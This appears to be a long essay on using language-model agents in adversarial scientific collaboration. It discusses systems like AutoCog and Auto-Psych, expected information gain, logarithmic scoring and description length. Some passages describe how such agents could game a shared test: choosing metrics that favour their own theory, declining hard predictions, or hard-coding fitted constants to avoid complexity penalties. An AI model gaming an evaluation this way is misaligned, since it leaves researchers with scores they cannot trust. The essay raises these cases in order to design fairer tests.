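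This design addresses the objection about brightness. If dark faces stand out against a background, they should do so wherever the participant lives, so brightness alone can't explain a difference that depends on who is a minority in the participant's community. The experiments found that people overestimated minority faces even more when the same group was a minority where they lived. This supports the original claim, and after seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

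The language models helped with two steps of the protocol, stating the disagreement and designing the study. As Mellers and colleagues acknowledge, no comparison group worked without the models, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. The rivals had agreed to work together and had an experienced organiser, so they might have converged anyway. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer, but a model that summarises one side's argument badly could seem just as impartial.

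Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published findings in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant and some let it lead. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led ones but no better than the teams without AI. Designing a test that rivals will accept is a different task from reproducing published findings, but organisers could compare AI-assisted and ordinary collaborations in the same way, by randomly assigning disputes to each.

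### Rival agents in a simulation

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, replaced the human rivals with language-model agents. The agents defended three established theories of how people learn categories:

- The generalized context model (GCM) holds that people classify a new object by its similarity to examples they remember.
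- RULEX holds that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions.
- SUSTAIN holds that people sort objects into clusters and add a new cluster when an object does not fit.

A program called GeCCo, which ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, turned each theory into executable code. In each cycle, the system first worked out where the models' predictions differed. The agents proposed experiments based on those differences, and the system discarded badly formed ones and selected the most informative of the rest. It then recorded each model's prediction, obtained the results and updated the probability of each theory. The agents interpreted the results and criticised one another's interpretations. Before the next cycle, they could revise their parameters and auxiliary claims.

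The system selects experiments by expected information gain, which is the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. For two theories, if p is the probability of theory A, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it, with each result weighted by its probability:

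EIG = H(p) − Σ P(y) H(p_y)

where P(y) is the probability of result y, and p_y is the probability of A after that result.

Suppose again that A and B are equally probable, and that A gives an effect a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.3. The effect then has a 55 per cent chance of appearing, which would raise the probability of A to 0.73 and leave 0.85 bits of uncertainty. It has a 45 per cent chance of not appearing, which would lower the probability of A to 0.22 and leave 0.76 bits. The weighted average is 0.81 bits, down from 1 bit before the experiment, so the experiment should provide 0.19 bits of information. If A predicted 0.6 and B predicted 0.5 for another experiment, it should provide only 0.007 bits, about one twenty-sixth as much, so the system would choose the first.

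Expected information gain also depends on what is already known. If earlier results had raised the probability of A to 95 per cent, the first experiment would have an expected gain of only 0.04 bits, and a different one might be more useful.

This rule replaces the negotiation between human rivals. An agent can propose an experiment that suits its theory but can't veto one that doesn't. But the rule is only as reliable as the probabilities the models supply, and it ignores any theory that no agent represents.

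Because one of the three theories had generated the simulated responses, the researchers could check whether the system identified the right one. They used four noise levels, replacing between 0 and 40 per cent of the responses with random ones. Without noise, the system always found the correct theory. It also found GCM at every noise level, and was reliable for SUSTAIN at all but the highest. But when RULEX was true and more than 10 per cent of the responses were random, a false theory came out ahead.

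Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo tends to write models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, choosing good experiments was not enough to give RULEX a fair test, because the code representing it was weak. A newer language model might write better code for RULEX. The failure matters because human participants can easily be inconsistent on more than a tenth of their choices.

### Rival agents with human participants

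AutoCog, a system by some of the same researchers, tests its theories on real people. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simple choice in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Participants see two fictitious products rated by several experts, along with each expert's accuracy, and pick the better product.

Psychologists have three standard theories of how people do this. According to "take-the-best", they follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently. According to "tallying", they count how many experts favour each product. According to the weighted-additive theory, they multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy and add up the results. Suppose an expert who is 90 per cent accurate favours product A, while experts who are 70 and 60 per cent accurate favour B. Take-the-best predicts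 that people will choose A. The other two theories predict B, tallying by two experts to one and the weighted-additive theory by 1.3 to 0.9.

AutoCog works in cycles of four stages. In the first, two agents each defend a theory. Each agent designs an experiment whose results its theory should predict better than the rival theory, and proposes a metric to measure the difference. AutoCog simulates both theories and accepts the experiment if the metric would separate them at the 1 per cent significance level with 25 participants. An agent may try up to three experiments, with up to four metrics each. If none passes, the last attempt goes ahead anyway, so some experiments may not distinguish the theories well.

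In the second stage, AutoCog recruits 25 people online for each experiment and pays them 80 cents each for six to eight minutes of work.

In the third, it simulates both theories on every experiment so far, including those that the rival agent designed, and compares the simulated metrics with the real ones. An arbiter agent reads the comparisons and decides which theory to change, and whether to rewrite only its code or replace both its wording and its code.

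In the fourth, another agent writes up to ten new versions. AutoCog keeps the one whose simulated results come closest to the observed results across all the experiments. The other theory continues unchanged, and the next cycle begins.

### Finding a theory that nobody supplied

Before using human participants, the researchers tested whether AutoCog could discover a strategy it had not started with. They generated choices from one of the three standard strategies, started the agents with other theories and ran five cycles. They then calculated the mean squared error between the share of simulated people who chose each product under the true strategy and the share under AutoCog's theories. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

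The starting theories had an average error of 0.066, and the final ones 0.013. The better of the two final theories in each run had an average error of 0.0025, which was not significantly worse than the true strategy. But the researchers could identify the better one only because they knew the true strategy.

AutoCog tolerated a lot of noise. Its average error was 0.011 when half of the responses were random and 0.029 when three-quarters were. It was less successful at recovering the mechanism behind the choices. A language model rated how similar each final theory was to the true strategy, on a scale where 1 means the same decision rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 with half of the responses random, and 0.53 with three-quarters random. A theory can therefore predict choices well without describing how people made them.

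The standard strategies appear in textbooks and therefore in the language model's training data, so the researchers also tried six unusual ones. AutoCog did well with alternating between A and B, repeating the previous answer and choosing at random, and fairly well with "take-the-worst", which consults the least accurate expert first. It found the exact mechanism of each of these four in at least two of three runs. The two harder strategies were relying entirely on the least accurate expert and going against the majority of the three standard theories. They had errors of 0.14 and 0.21, and AutoCog needed 20 cycles to find theories that behaved somewhat like them.

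### Does rivalry between the agents help?

AutoCog's researchers also tested whether the agents need to be adversaries. In some simulations, they told the agent designing the experiment that it had "no stake in either theory". These neutral agents designed experiments that separated the theories about as well as the adversarial ones did. AutoCog recovered take-the-best and take-the-worst equally well with both kinds of agent, but it recovered the strategy of repeating the previous answer in all three runs with adversarial agents and in none of the three with neutral agents.

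That is weak evidence for rivalry. If the instructions made no difference, three successes in six runs would all fall on the same side by chance one time in ten. Instructing a language model to compete may also fail to give it the motivation that human adversaries have.

The agents' experiment designs had a clearer effect. With them, AutoCog found take-the-worst in two of three runs and the repetition strategy in all three. When the researchers replaced these designs with random ones, AutoCog found neither strategy in any run, though it still found take-the-best in all three.

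In another comparison, the researchers replaced the agents' metrics with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of predictions are and equals the expected information gain when both sets are equally likely to be right. They applied it to pairs of consecutive choices and averaged it over the experiment. AutoCog again recovered only take-the-best.

This doesn't prove that expected information gain selects poor experiments, because the researchers also used the divergence to score the theories. They also pooled the participants, and Jagadish and colleagues found that individual differences were important for detecting repetition. A fixed measure can miss a difference that an agent would look for. But an agent that chooses its own metric can more easily choose one that favours its theory, which is why AutoCog also scores each theory on its rival's metric.

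### Ten studies with 250 people

In the first human run, all ratings were either 0 or 1, and AutoCog started with two theories, take-the-best and weighted-additive. Over five cycles, it ran ten online studies with 250 people in total. The error of its best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth, which means the typical gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to about 10.

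The winning theory holds that people weight each expert by a power of that expert's accuracy:

weight = accuracy^γ

where γ varies from person to person. If γ is 0, every expert counts equally, as in tallying. If it is 1, the result is the weighted-additive theory. If it is large, the most accurate expert dominates, as in take-the-best. In the earlier example, someone with a γ of 5 would give the best expert a weight of 0.59 and the other two a combined weight of 0.25, and would choose product A.

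AutoCog found this theory by the second cycle and kept it in every later one, even though a rival agent tried each time to design an experiment that the theory would predict badly. This is better evidence for the theory than its final error, which is calculated partly from results that AutoCog used to write the theory.

AutoCog's theory also predicted held-out data from a study that other psychologists had published more than a decade earlier, though less accurately. Its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted-additive theory and almost 0.08 for each of the other two. Its predictions were typically off by about 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the best of the old theories, which is a modest improvement. The theory was not entirely new, since two other teams had independently found similar models with the help of AI.

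### A tie, and how the researchers broke it

For the second run, the researchers allowed ratings on a longer scale, such as 0 to 5, and started with take-the-best and tallying. Both theories ignore the size of a difference in ratings, so they were easy to beat, and AutoCog discarded them within two cycles. After another ten studies it had two theories left, each with an error of 0.0180.

Under the first, "diminishing returns", a one-point difference matters more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, so a rise from 0 to 1 would impress people more than a rise from 4 to 5. Under the second, "satisficing", people only ask whether a rating is good enough, and ignore differences between ratings on the same side of that threshold.

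After the tie, the researchers examined the predictions and preferred diminishing returns. Satisficing predicted a nearly even split, between 45 and 55 per cent, for 72 of the 134 pairs of products, while diminishing returns did so for only 27. The researchers thought these cautious predictions explained satisficing's slightly higher correlation with people's choices.

Theories that make bolder predictions deserve credit if they are just as accurate, so the choice was reasonable. But the researchers made it after seeing the results, and neither the arbiter agent nor any rule in AutoCog called for it. In a human collaboration, supporters of satisficing could have objected that nobody had agreed to this criterion. They could also have pointed to satisficing's higher correlation (0.80, compared with 0.77 for diminishing returns), although the difference was not significant. A written agreement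 would have avoided the problem by stating in advance how to break a tie, or that a tie favours neither side.

The scores may not be comparable. AutoCog changes one theory at the end of every cycle, including the last, so it wrote the code for at least one of the two finalists after all ten studies were complete. That theory's score partly measures its fit to data already collected. A sixth cycle would have tested both theories on new participants.

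### The preregistered follow-up

The researchers ran a new test, but they designed it themselves and included only one of the finalists. They preregistered three predictions of diminishing returns, then recruited 50 people to test the first and 100 to test the other two.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| When diminishing returns and an older theory disagree, people will more often choose as diminishing returns predicts | Confirmed: 63 per cent of choices against the weighted-additive theory, 68 per cent against tallying and 63 per cent against take-the-best |
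| People will prefer a one-point advantage low on the scale to an equal advantage high on it | Confirmed: 58.2 per cent of choices, with a 95 per cent interval from 54.3 to 62.1 |
| A difference in ratings will affect choices less if every rating moves up the scale | Weakly supported: 77.4 per cent chose the target product at the low end and 74.5 per cent at the high end |

The third result is a difference of 0.029, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.003 to 0.061. It passed the preregistered test with a p-value of 0.036, but that test was one-sided, meaning it counted only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The one-sided test was legitimate because the researchers chose it in advance, but the effect is small and could be close to zero.

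All three predictions specified only a direction. AutoCog's theories are programs that can predict the size of an effect, so the researchers could have made the test more severe by registering numerical predictions.

The first prediction is still good evidence against the older theories, since they predicted the opposite choices. But the follow-up doesn't settle the tie, because satisficing could also explain the second result. In one of the paper's examples, product A has ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and B has 0, 5, 2 and 2. Someone who accepts a rating of 1 but not 0 would choose A. Someone who requires a 5 would choose B, and most other people would have to guess. If low thresholds are more common than high ones, satisficing also predicts that most people will prefer A. The same reasoning applies to the third prediction.

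Jagadish and colleagues call the finding new, and none of the three standard theories predicts it. They also note that it resembles diminishing sensitivity, a central idea of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory. AutoCog's contribution was to apply that idea to experts' ratings and propose a specific formula.

### Who arbitrates, and who may revise

Both automated systems differ from the human protocol in how they treat a theory that has just done badly.

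| Question | 2001 protocol | April 2026 simulation | AutoCog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | The adversaries agree on it, and the arbiter settles disputes | The agents propose tests, and expected information gain selects one | Each agent designs one test per cycle, which AutoCog checks by simulation |
| Who arbitrates? | A person whom both sides trust | No separate arbiter; the system updates the theories' probabilities | A language-model agent that sees the results of all the experiments |
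| Who may revise a theory, and when? | Its advocate, who may propose one further experiment to test the new explanation | Its own agent, after every result, but only the parameters and auxiliary claims | A separate agent, after every cycle, if the arbiter selects that theory |

In the April simulation, the agents can repair a theory as soon as a result goes against it, as Kahneman and Treisman did. This is less harmful than it was for them, because another experiment always follows. But the paper does not specify whether the system recalculates the probabilities of earlier results under the revised model. If it keeps the old probabilities, they describe the model before the revision, and if it recalculates them, the agent may have chosen its revision to fit those results.

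In AutoCog, an arbiter decides which theory to change, so no agent can preserve a failed theory by refusing to concede, as human adversaries often do. But the arbiter must always select one, even if both theories are doing well or the evidence is too weak to choose between them. An arbiter in a human project can report that the results are inconclusive, and may learn something from the disagreement. The AutoCog arbiter's instructions also state that a new theory is often better than new code for an old one.

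The arbiter's independence is also limited, because the same language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, serves as the arbiter, both rivals and the agent that revises the theories. A human arbiter is at least a different person from the rivals. However, AutoCog keeps a complete record of its experiments, verdicts and theories, which few human arbiters could do, and other researchers can use it to check the arbiter's decisions.

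People set the limits of the search as well. They chose the task, the starting theories, the range of possible experiments and the form that a theory's code must take. They also decided that AutoCog should reward accurate predictions, without any separate score for parsimony.

### Does the code match the theory?

AutoCog checks that each program runs and compares its predictions with the data, but readers will remember the verbal theory that accompanies the program. Nothing checks that the program faithfully implements that theory, as Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge. A program can succeed or fail because of a detail that is not in the theory.

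The published code for satisficing contains a possible example. It draws each simulated person's threshold at random between 0 and 10, whatever the length of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, about half of these people would have a threshold above the highest possible rating. They would consider every product unsatisfactory and guess every time, which pushes the program's predictions towards an even split. The verbal theory doesn't imply that half of all people guess. The researchers rejected satisficing because so many of its predictions were close to even, which this line of code may have partly caused on short scales.

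## Can an agent that seeks coherence and one that seeks data fit be held to the same standard?

In the systems built by Chandramouli and colleagues and by Jagadish and colleagues, rival agents defended different theories, but each system judged all its theories by how well they predicted the responses of its simulated or human participants. An agent built to maximise coherence and an agent built to maximise data fit would disagree about how to judge theories. They can still be held to the same standard if both have to give probabilities for observations that neither has seen. That standard covers only what their models predict, and some of the details that people must settle beforehand favour one agent or the other.

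### Differences of taste

Kahneman and his adversaries mostly disagreed about what is true. He and Hertwig explained the students' estimates of feminist bank tellers differently, but both accepted that more estimates would be relevant evidence. The two agents, by contrast, could agree on every fact, including all ten of the student's pendulum timings, and still choose different models.

Human scientists differ in this way too. In his Edge lecture, Kahneman listed the positions he would never give up and found that they were all either "methodological preferences" or "tastes for theories". He accepted an experiment as a challenge to his views only if it used his preferred methods. He disliked reducing thought to flow charts and mathematical models. He had formed these tastes by his early twenties, and came to think that many of his critics had different tastes, which no experiment could change.

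Daniel Kahneman's work with Gary Klein shows how much two people can settle despite having different attitudes toward experts. After six or seven years, they published "A Failure to Disagree", which set out three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Klein still admired experts, and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing smug ones fail. They could agree because they had asked when intuition is reliable, and the answer to that doesn't depend on how a person feels about experts.

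An agent with a single objective is worse placed than either man. An agent rewarded only for coherence has no reason to accept a test that a coherent model might fail, and one rewarded only for fit to existing data has no reason to consider new data. But developers can change an agent's objective at any time, whereas nobody could change Kahneman's tastes. The developers must therefore agree on the test themselves.

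*Unknown Unknowns* (2026), an article on machine learning in physics, argues that discovery systems based on language models lack taste altogether. It defines taste as a physicist's sense of which explanation, among several that fit the data, is likely to hold in new conditions. Much of this sense consists of a preference for simple explanations that connect with existing theory and a suspicion of laws that fit one set of conditions for the wrong reason. On this definition, taste is partly a forecast about which models will generalise, and new observations can test that forecast.

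### How coherence can mislead

A model can be coherent because it claims very little. "A pendulum's period depends on its physical circumstances" agrees with Newton's laws and contradicts nothing, but no measurement of the period could count against it. A model can also become more coherent by adding claims that tie it together, but each added claim may be false. In the Linda problem, "feminist bank teller" fits Linda's description better than "bank teller" does, but it can't be more probable.

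Coherence is sometimes good evidence of truth. If several doubtful witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, the simplest explanation may be that it is true. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, asked whether any measure of coherence is "truth conducive", meaning that a higher value always means a higher probability of truth. He assumed favourable conditions, in which the witnesses are independent, each report is at least slightly credible, and the witnesses in the cases compared are equally likely to be reliable.

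In his simplest case, two witnesses make the same claim, which had a probability of h before they spoke. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise the witness is only guessing, and makes the claim with probability h whether or not it is true. After both reports, the probability of the claim is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

One proposed measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true together by the product of their separate probabilities. When two witnesses make the same claim, this equals 1 divided by the claim's prior probability, so agreement on something unlikely counts as more coherent. A claim with a prior probability of 0.1 has a coherence of 10, and one with a prior probability of 0.4 has a coherence of 2.5. If each witness has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, the claims end up with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.89, so the more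 coherent claim is more probable. If the chance is only 10 per cent, they end up at 0.33 and 0.52, so the less coherent claim is more probable.

The measure can't account for this, because it depends only on what the witnesses claim, not on how reliable they are. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes between such cases will sometimes rank them wrongly. A measure that treats all perfect agreement as equally coherent avoids this error, but it doesn't help us decide which claim to believe.

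Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 book, using three reports that were not identical. They compared sets with equal initial probabilities, which answers the objection that it is unfair to compare a claim with a probability of 0.1 to one with a probability of 0.4. Olsson thinks they proved less than they stated, because their proof does not rule out a measure that rates their two cases as equally coherent. The title of Bovens and Hartmann's later paper, *Why there cannot be a single probabilistic measure of coherence* (2005), shows that they kept their position. A review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that the force of his result depends on whether one accepts his assumptions.

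For a theory written by an AI agent, those assumptions are probably too generous. Olsson notes that coherence is worth nothing if the witnesses have "fudged their story into agreement". An agent that writes every claim in a theory and revises the claims until they agree has done much the same. Measurements of g from pendulums and from falling stones also agree, but people made them separately and the results could have differed. A coherence-seeking agent would produce evidence by finding agreements of that kind, but not by making its own claims consistent.

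Olsson's theorem is about reports, and most of the hypotheses in a theory are not reports. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's account of explanatory coherence, hypotheses and evidence form a network, and a person accepts or rejects each one to satisfy as many of the connections as possible. Olsson suspects that the same difficulty arises there, though he does not prove it. Thagard himself doubted that anyone could quantify the claim that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism. A developer who wants an agent to maximise coherence still needs a number, and would have to get it by, for example, counting assumptions or asking a language model for a rating.

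### How a good fit can mislead

Data fit is easier to measure than coherence, but a good fit on its own is weak evidence. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether the theory would have fitted any other plausible outcome. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

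The student's ten-constant polynomial fails their test completely. It could have passed through any ten timings, including a set in which longer pendulums swung faster, so its perfect fit gives no reason to believe it. The textbook law would have missed most of the points if the period had not risen with the square root of the length.

When critics offered Kepler's laws as a counterexample, Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that Kepler's work was good practice, because anyone could see how observations of the planets might have contradicted his laws. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise holds that a fit is persuasive only if the theory could plausibly have failed.

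AI agents already produce wrong equations that fit the data well. *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) describes an agent that recalls an equation from a language model's memory, writes code for it, fits it to measurements and evaluates the result. With both GPT-4 and GPT-5, the agent recalled the Hall–Petch equation, a textbook relation between a metal's strength and its grain size. It had more trouble with Kuhn's equation, a specialised formula for how an energy gap in chain-like molecules changes with chain length. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on Kuhn's equation, but the agent could still return an incorrect or incomplete equation with a strong numerical fit. Newer models recall more equations, but they can also try more wrong ones in search of a good fit.

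### Scoring predictions in bits

The logarithmic score is one standard that both agents could share. Each model states a probability for every possible outcome, and pays a cost that depends on the probability it gave to what happened:

cost in bits = −log₂ p

A model that assigned the observed outcome a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.32 bits. The penalty is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 6.6 bits at 0.01, and infinite at zero. The model with the lowest total penalty on held-out data ranks first.

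Under the logarithmic score, an agent expects the lowest penalty when it states the probability its evidence supports. If that probability is 0.7, stating it gives an expected penalty of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for exaggerating to 0.9 and exactly 1 bit for retreating to 0.5. The score also agrees with the likelihood ratio, because the difference between two theories' penalties is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. If theory A gives an effect a probability of 0.8, theory B gives it 0.3, and the effect appears, A's penalty is 1.42 bits lower than B's, and 2 to the power of 1.42 is about 8/3, the likelihood ratio.

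*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, an automated psychology system that already chooses its theories with a score of this type. One agent looks for patterns in human data that the best current model fails to reproduce, and another writes new models to capture them. The system keeps the models with the best expected log predictive density, which estimates the logarithmic score on new data.

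In one set of experiments, 359 people made 23,104 choices about which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. The winning model compares how often a sequence alternates with each person's own ideal, and adds penalties for long streaks and for unequal numbers of heads and tails. It has 17 constants for the whole group and six more for each person, while the most complex older theory has seven for the group and none for individuals. When the researchers removed parts of their discovered models, they found that a good fit required much of the complexity.

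Both of Auto-Psych's agents work to improve data fit, since the critic looks only for patterns that the model has missed. Neither is assigned to check whether the model's parts belong together. The winning model draws on both Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people compare a sequence with a mental picture of randomness and a rival account in which people look for signs of an orderly process. A coherence-seeking agent might have asked which of the two accounts the model supports.

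### Charging for the model as well

Description length, the other candidate, adds the cost of stating the model to the cost of the data:

total = L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(data given model) is the number needed to record the observations for someone who already has the model. The second term equals the model's logarithmic loss on the data used to build it. A model lowers the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to write down the model.

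Suppose a botanist records which of 100 seedlings survived a frost, and half of them did. There are three models on offer.

- A bare rule gives every seedling an even chance. It takes 10 bits to state, and each outcome then costs 1 bit.
- A lookup table lists what happened to each seedling. The list takes 100 bits and the instruction to read from it takes 5, after which the data cost nothing.
- A shelter rule gives sheltered seedlings an 85 per cent chance of survival and exposed ones a 15 per cent chance. It takes 30 bits to state. It favoured the right outcome for 85 of the 100 seedlings, so the data cost about 60 bits.

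The botanist then scores the same models on 100 new seedlings from the same field.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total | Bits for 100 new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rule | 10 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Lookup table | 105 | 0 | 105 | About 333 |
| Shelter rule | 30 | 60 | 90 | About 60 |

An agent that wants as few assumptions as possible will choose the bare rule, and an agent that wants the closest fit will choose the lookup table. Neither would have chosen the shelter rule, but it has the best total and best predicts the new seedlings.

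The figure of 333 depends on how the lookup table predicts seedlings not on its list. If it repeated the old list in order with complete certainty, its first mistake would add an infinite number of bits. The table in the example repeats the list with 99 per cent confidence and is wrong about half the time. Its agent could give every new seedling an even chance, which would reduce the figure to 100 bits, but then the table would predict no better than the bare rule.

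The two standards give different results for second place. The lookup table beats the bare rule by 5 bits on description length but does far worse on new data. Listing 100 evenly split outcomes takes 100 bits without a model, so neither the table nor the rule compresses the data. The 5-bit difference reflects only how many words it takes to state each one, and a sensible agreement would treat so small a gap as a tie.

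### Ignoring the agents' motives

The argument for a shared standard is that others can see how an agent's predictions score but not what objective it pursued. The same prediction gets the same score whether the agent sought coherence or a close fit to the data.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave this position a theoretical basis in 1994. They argued that scientists are right to prefer simple models because simple models tend to predict better, and they drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. If k is the number of constants a model adjusts to the data, and ln L is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives those data after the adjustment, then its expected score on new data of the same kind is roughly

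ln L − k

An extra constant is therefore worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than one unit. If Forster and Sober are right, the two agents pursue the same goal by different methods, at least as far as coherence means having few assumptions. New data can then show which method works better.

Private objectives can still do harm under a public score, because they determine which models are tested. If the two agents submit only the bare rule and the lookup table, the bare rule wins with 100 bits to the table's 333. The botanist would conclude that survival is a matter of luck without anyone having tested the shelter rule.

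If the developer rewarded both agents with the public score, both would look for something like the shelter rule, but they would no longer be rivals with different objectives. It would be better to let each agent propose and criticise changes according to its private objective, and use the public score to decide which changes to keep. Adding shelter to the bare rule adds 20 bits for the model but removes 40 for the data. Replacing the lookup table's list with the shelter rule removes 75 bits for the model but adds 60 for the data. Both changes lower the total and lead to the same model.

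### What a predictive score misses

The logarithmic score penalizes overfitting severely, but it can reward incoherence. Suppose a model gives separate probabilities that a seedling will survive and that it will die, and a poorly designed test scores only the answer for the outcome that occurs. A model that answers 0.6 to both has a loss of 0.74 bits whatever happens, while one that answers 0.5 to both has a loss of 1 bit. A gambler with the first model's beliefs would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the seedling lives and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it dies, and would lose 20 pence every time.

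An arbiter can catch this by checking that the probabilities add up to one and asking related questions. No model should give "sheltered and alive" a higher probability than "alive", the rule used in the Linda study.

Contradictions can also lie deeper in a model. A program might use one value of g for short pendulums and another for long ones in the same room, because the difference happens to cancel an error in the stopwatch. Its predictions for those pendulums would be excellent, so scoring them would not reveal the problem. The arbiter could find it by deriving the same quantity in two ways and comparing the answers.

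Olsson's theorem does not undermine checks for contradictions, because they don't need a measure of how coherent a model is. If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, however reliable their sources. Even so, a contradiction should be recorded as a defect but should not disqualify the model. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom contradicted the electrodynamics it partly relied on, yet it predicted the spectrum of hydrogen.

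A coherence-seeking agent might also decline to predict, on the grounds that its theory does not cover the case. If the test skips those cases, an agent can answer only the easy ones. Suppose it answers for 20 of the 100 new seedlings and loses just 0.1 bits on each. Its average loss would look much better than the shelter rule's 0.6. If the agreement instead scores every refusal as a 50% prediction, which loses 1 bit, the agent loses 2 bits on its answers and 80 on its refusals. Its total is then 82 bits, compared with about 60 for the shelter rule.

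This penalizes vagueness, but it doesn't show how badly each model could have scored. The bare rule's penalty is exactly 100 bits whatever happens to the seedlings, so no result could count against it. If shelter had made no difference, the shelter rule would have been right about half the time, and its penalty would have been about 149 bits. Roberts and Pashler's questions are useful here, and an arbiter could ask each agent to state before the test which results would most increase its model's penalty.

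### Does choosing the score take a side?

A sceptic could object that the choice of score decides which agent wins. The logarithmic score measures data fit, even when the data are new. Description length rewards simplicity, and someone has to decide by how much. *Unknown Unknowns* also argues that there is no clear metric for what counts as a scientific discovery.

The size of the penalty for each constant is disputed. *Bayes not Bust!* (Dowe, Gardner and Oppy) rejects the use of Akaike's criterion to define simplicity. It prefers minimum message length, a form of description length, and argues that this works well on many statistical problems where Akaike's criterion does not. Another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, gives a model with k constants a penalty of (k/2) ln n, where n is the number of observations. With Auto-Psych's 23,104 choices, that is about 7.2 bits per constant,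 compared with 1.44 bits under Akaike's criterion.

For Auto-Psych's ten extra group constants, the penalty would be about 14 bits under Akaike's rule and 72 under the Bayesian one. Both are tiny compared with the 23,104-bit score from guessing every choice by coin toss. But the model also has six constants for each of the 359 people. Counting all 2,154 in full would add about 3,100 bits under Akaike's rule and 15,600 under the Bayesian one. A full count exaggerates the model's flexibility, because models of this kind usually pull each person's constants towards the group average, but the two sides would have to agree on how much to reduce the count. Prystawski and colleagues compared models using both rules as well as their main score.

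An agent can also avoid a penalty on adjustable constants by fitting the ten-constant polynomial, writing the resulting numbers into its program and presenting it as a model with nothing left to adjust. Philosophers call this the sub-family problem, and Forster and Sober raised it themselves. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that trading fit against simplicity works only among models that someone had a positive reason to consider independently of the current data. A penalty on description length is harder to avoid, since the digits take up the same number of bits whatever the agent calls them.

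But a model's description length depends on the language it is written in. If the botanist's language had a single word for the shelter rule, the rule might take 10 bits instead of 30. This could help the coherence-seeking agent, because the two sides could put accepted theory into a shared library that doesn't count toward a model's length. The pendulum law would then have a very short description, since the library would already contain Newton's mechanics and the value of g.

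The same library would penalise a correct model that breaks with accepted theory. In 1915, general relativity would have taken far more bits to state than another application of Newton's laws. But this penalty is fixed, while the benefit of better predictions grows with the number of observations. A model that saves 0.4 bits per observation makes up a penalty of 100 bits after 250 observations.

The choice of held-out data also favours one agent or the other. A test confined to familiar conditions, such as the 55-centimetre pendulum, favours the agent that seeks data fit, while a test in distant conditions often favours the agent that seeks coherence. However, a flexible model fitted to wide swings could predict a 60-degree swing more accurately than the textbook law.

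Leaving the choice to a judge would not make it neutral, because a judge who hears only arguments will tend to favour the model with the better story, which gives the coherence-seeking agent an advantage. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) contrasts systems in which language models pick hypotheses through simulated debates and tournaments with its own method, which calculates how probable each model made the data. This calculation averages over all the values that a model's constants could have taken, so it penalises flexibility without a separate count of the constants.

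The sceptic is right that no score is neutral, but the choice of score matters mainly when the contest is close. In the seedling example, the shelter rule would keep the lowest total unless a new language added more than 15 bits to its length relative to the lookup table's. The two sides could agree on several reasonable scores in advance and declare a draw unless the same model leads on all of them.

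### What a fair test needs

"Partly" has the best support of the three answers. Both agents can be held to the same standard for prediction, with consistency checked separately, but nobody has a measure of coherence good enough to put on the same scale as prediction. A fair test would have to meet four conditions.

Both agents need the same data and background literature, or one may win because it had more information. The held-out observations should also be new, since a language model may have been trained on published ones. The agent that Alfred and Sundararaghavan built was designed to recall its equations from memory, which helped it find them but would spoil a test that relied on old measurements.

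Both agents must give probabilities. The textbook law's prediction of 2.84 seconds needs a spread, such as a 95 per cent chance of falling within 0.05 seconds. The polynomial's agent must also give a spread, and it will score very badly if it claims that precision at two metres. The agreement should state the penalty for refusing to predict and how much of the held-out data will come from unfamiliar conditions.

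Both agents also have to pass the same consistency checks, for contradictions and for vagueness, even though contradictions are the more obvious weakness of the agent that seeks data fit and vagueness of the one that seeks coherence. The fit-seeking agent can be vague about conditions it has not met, and a long theory written for coherence can contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

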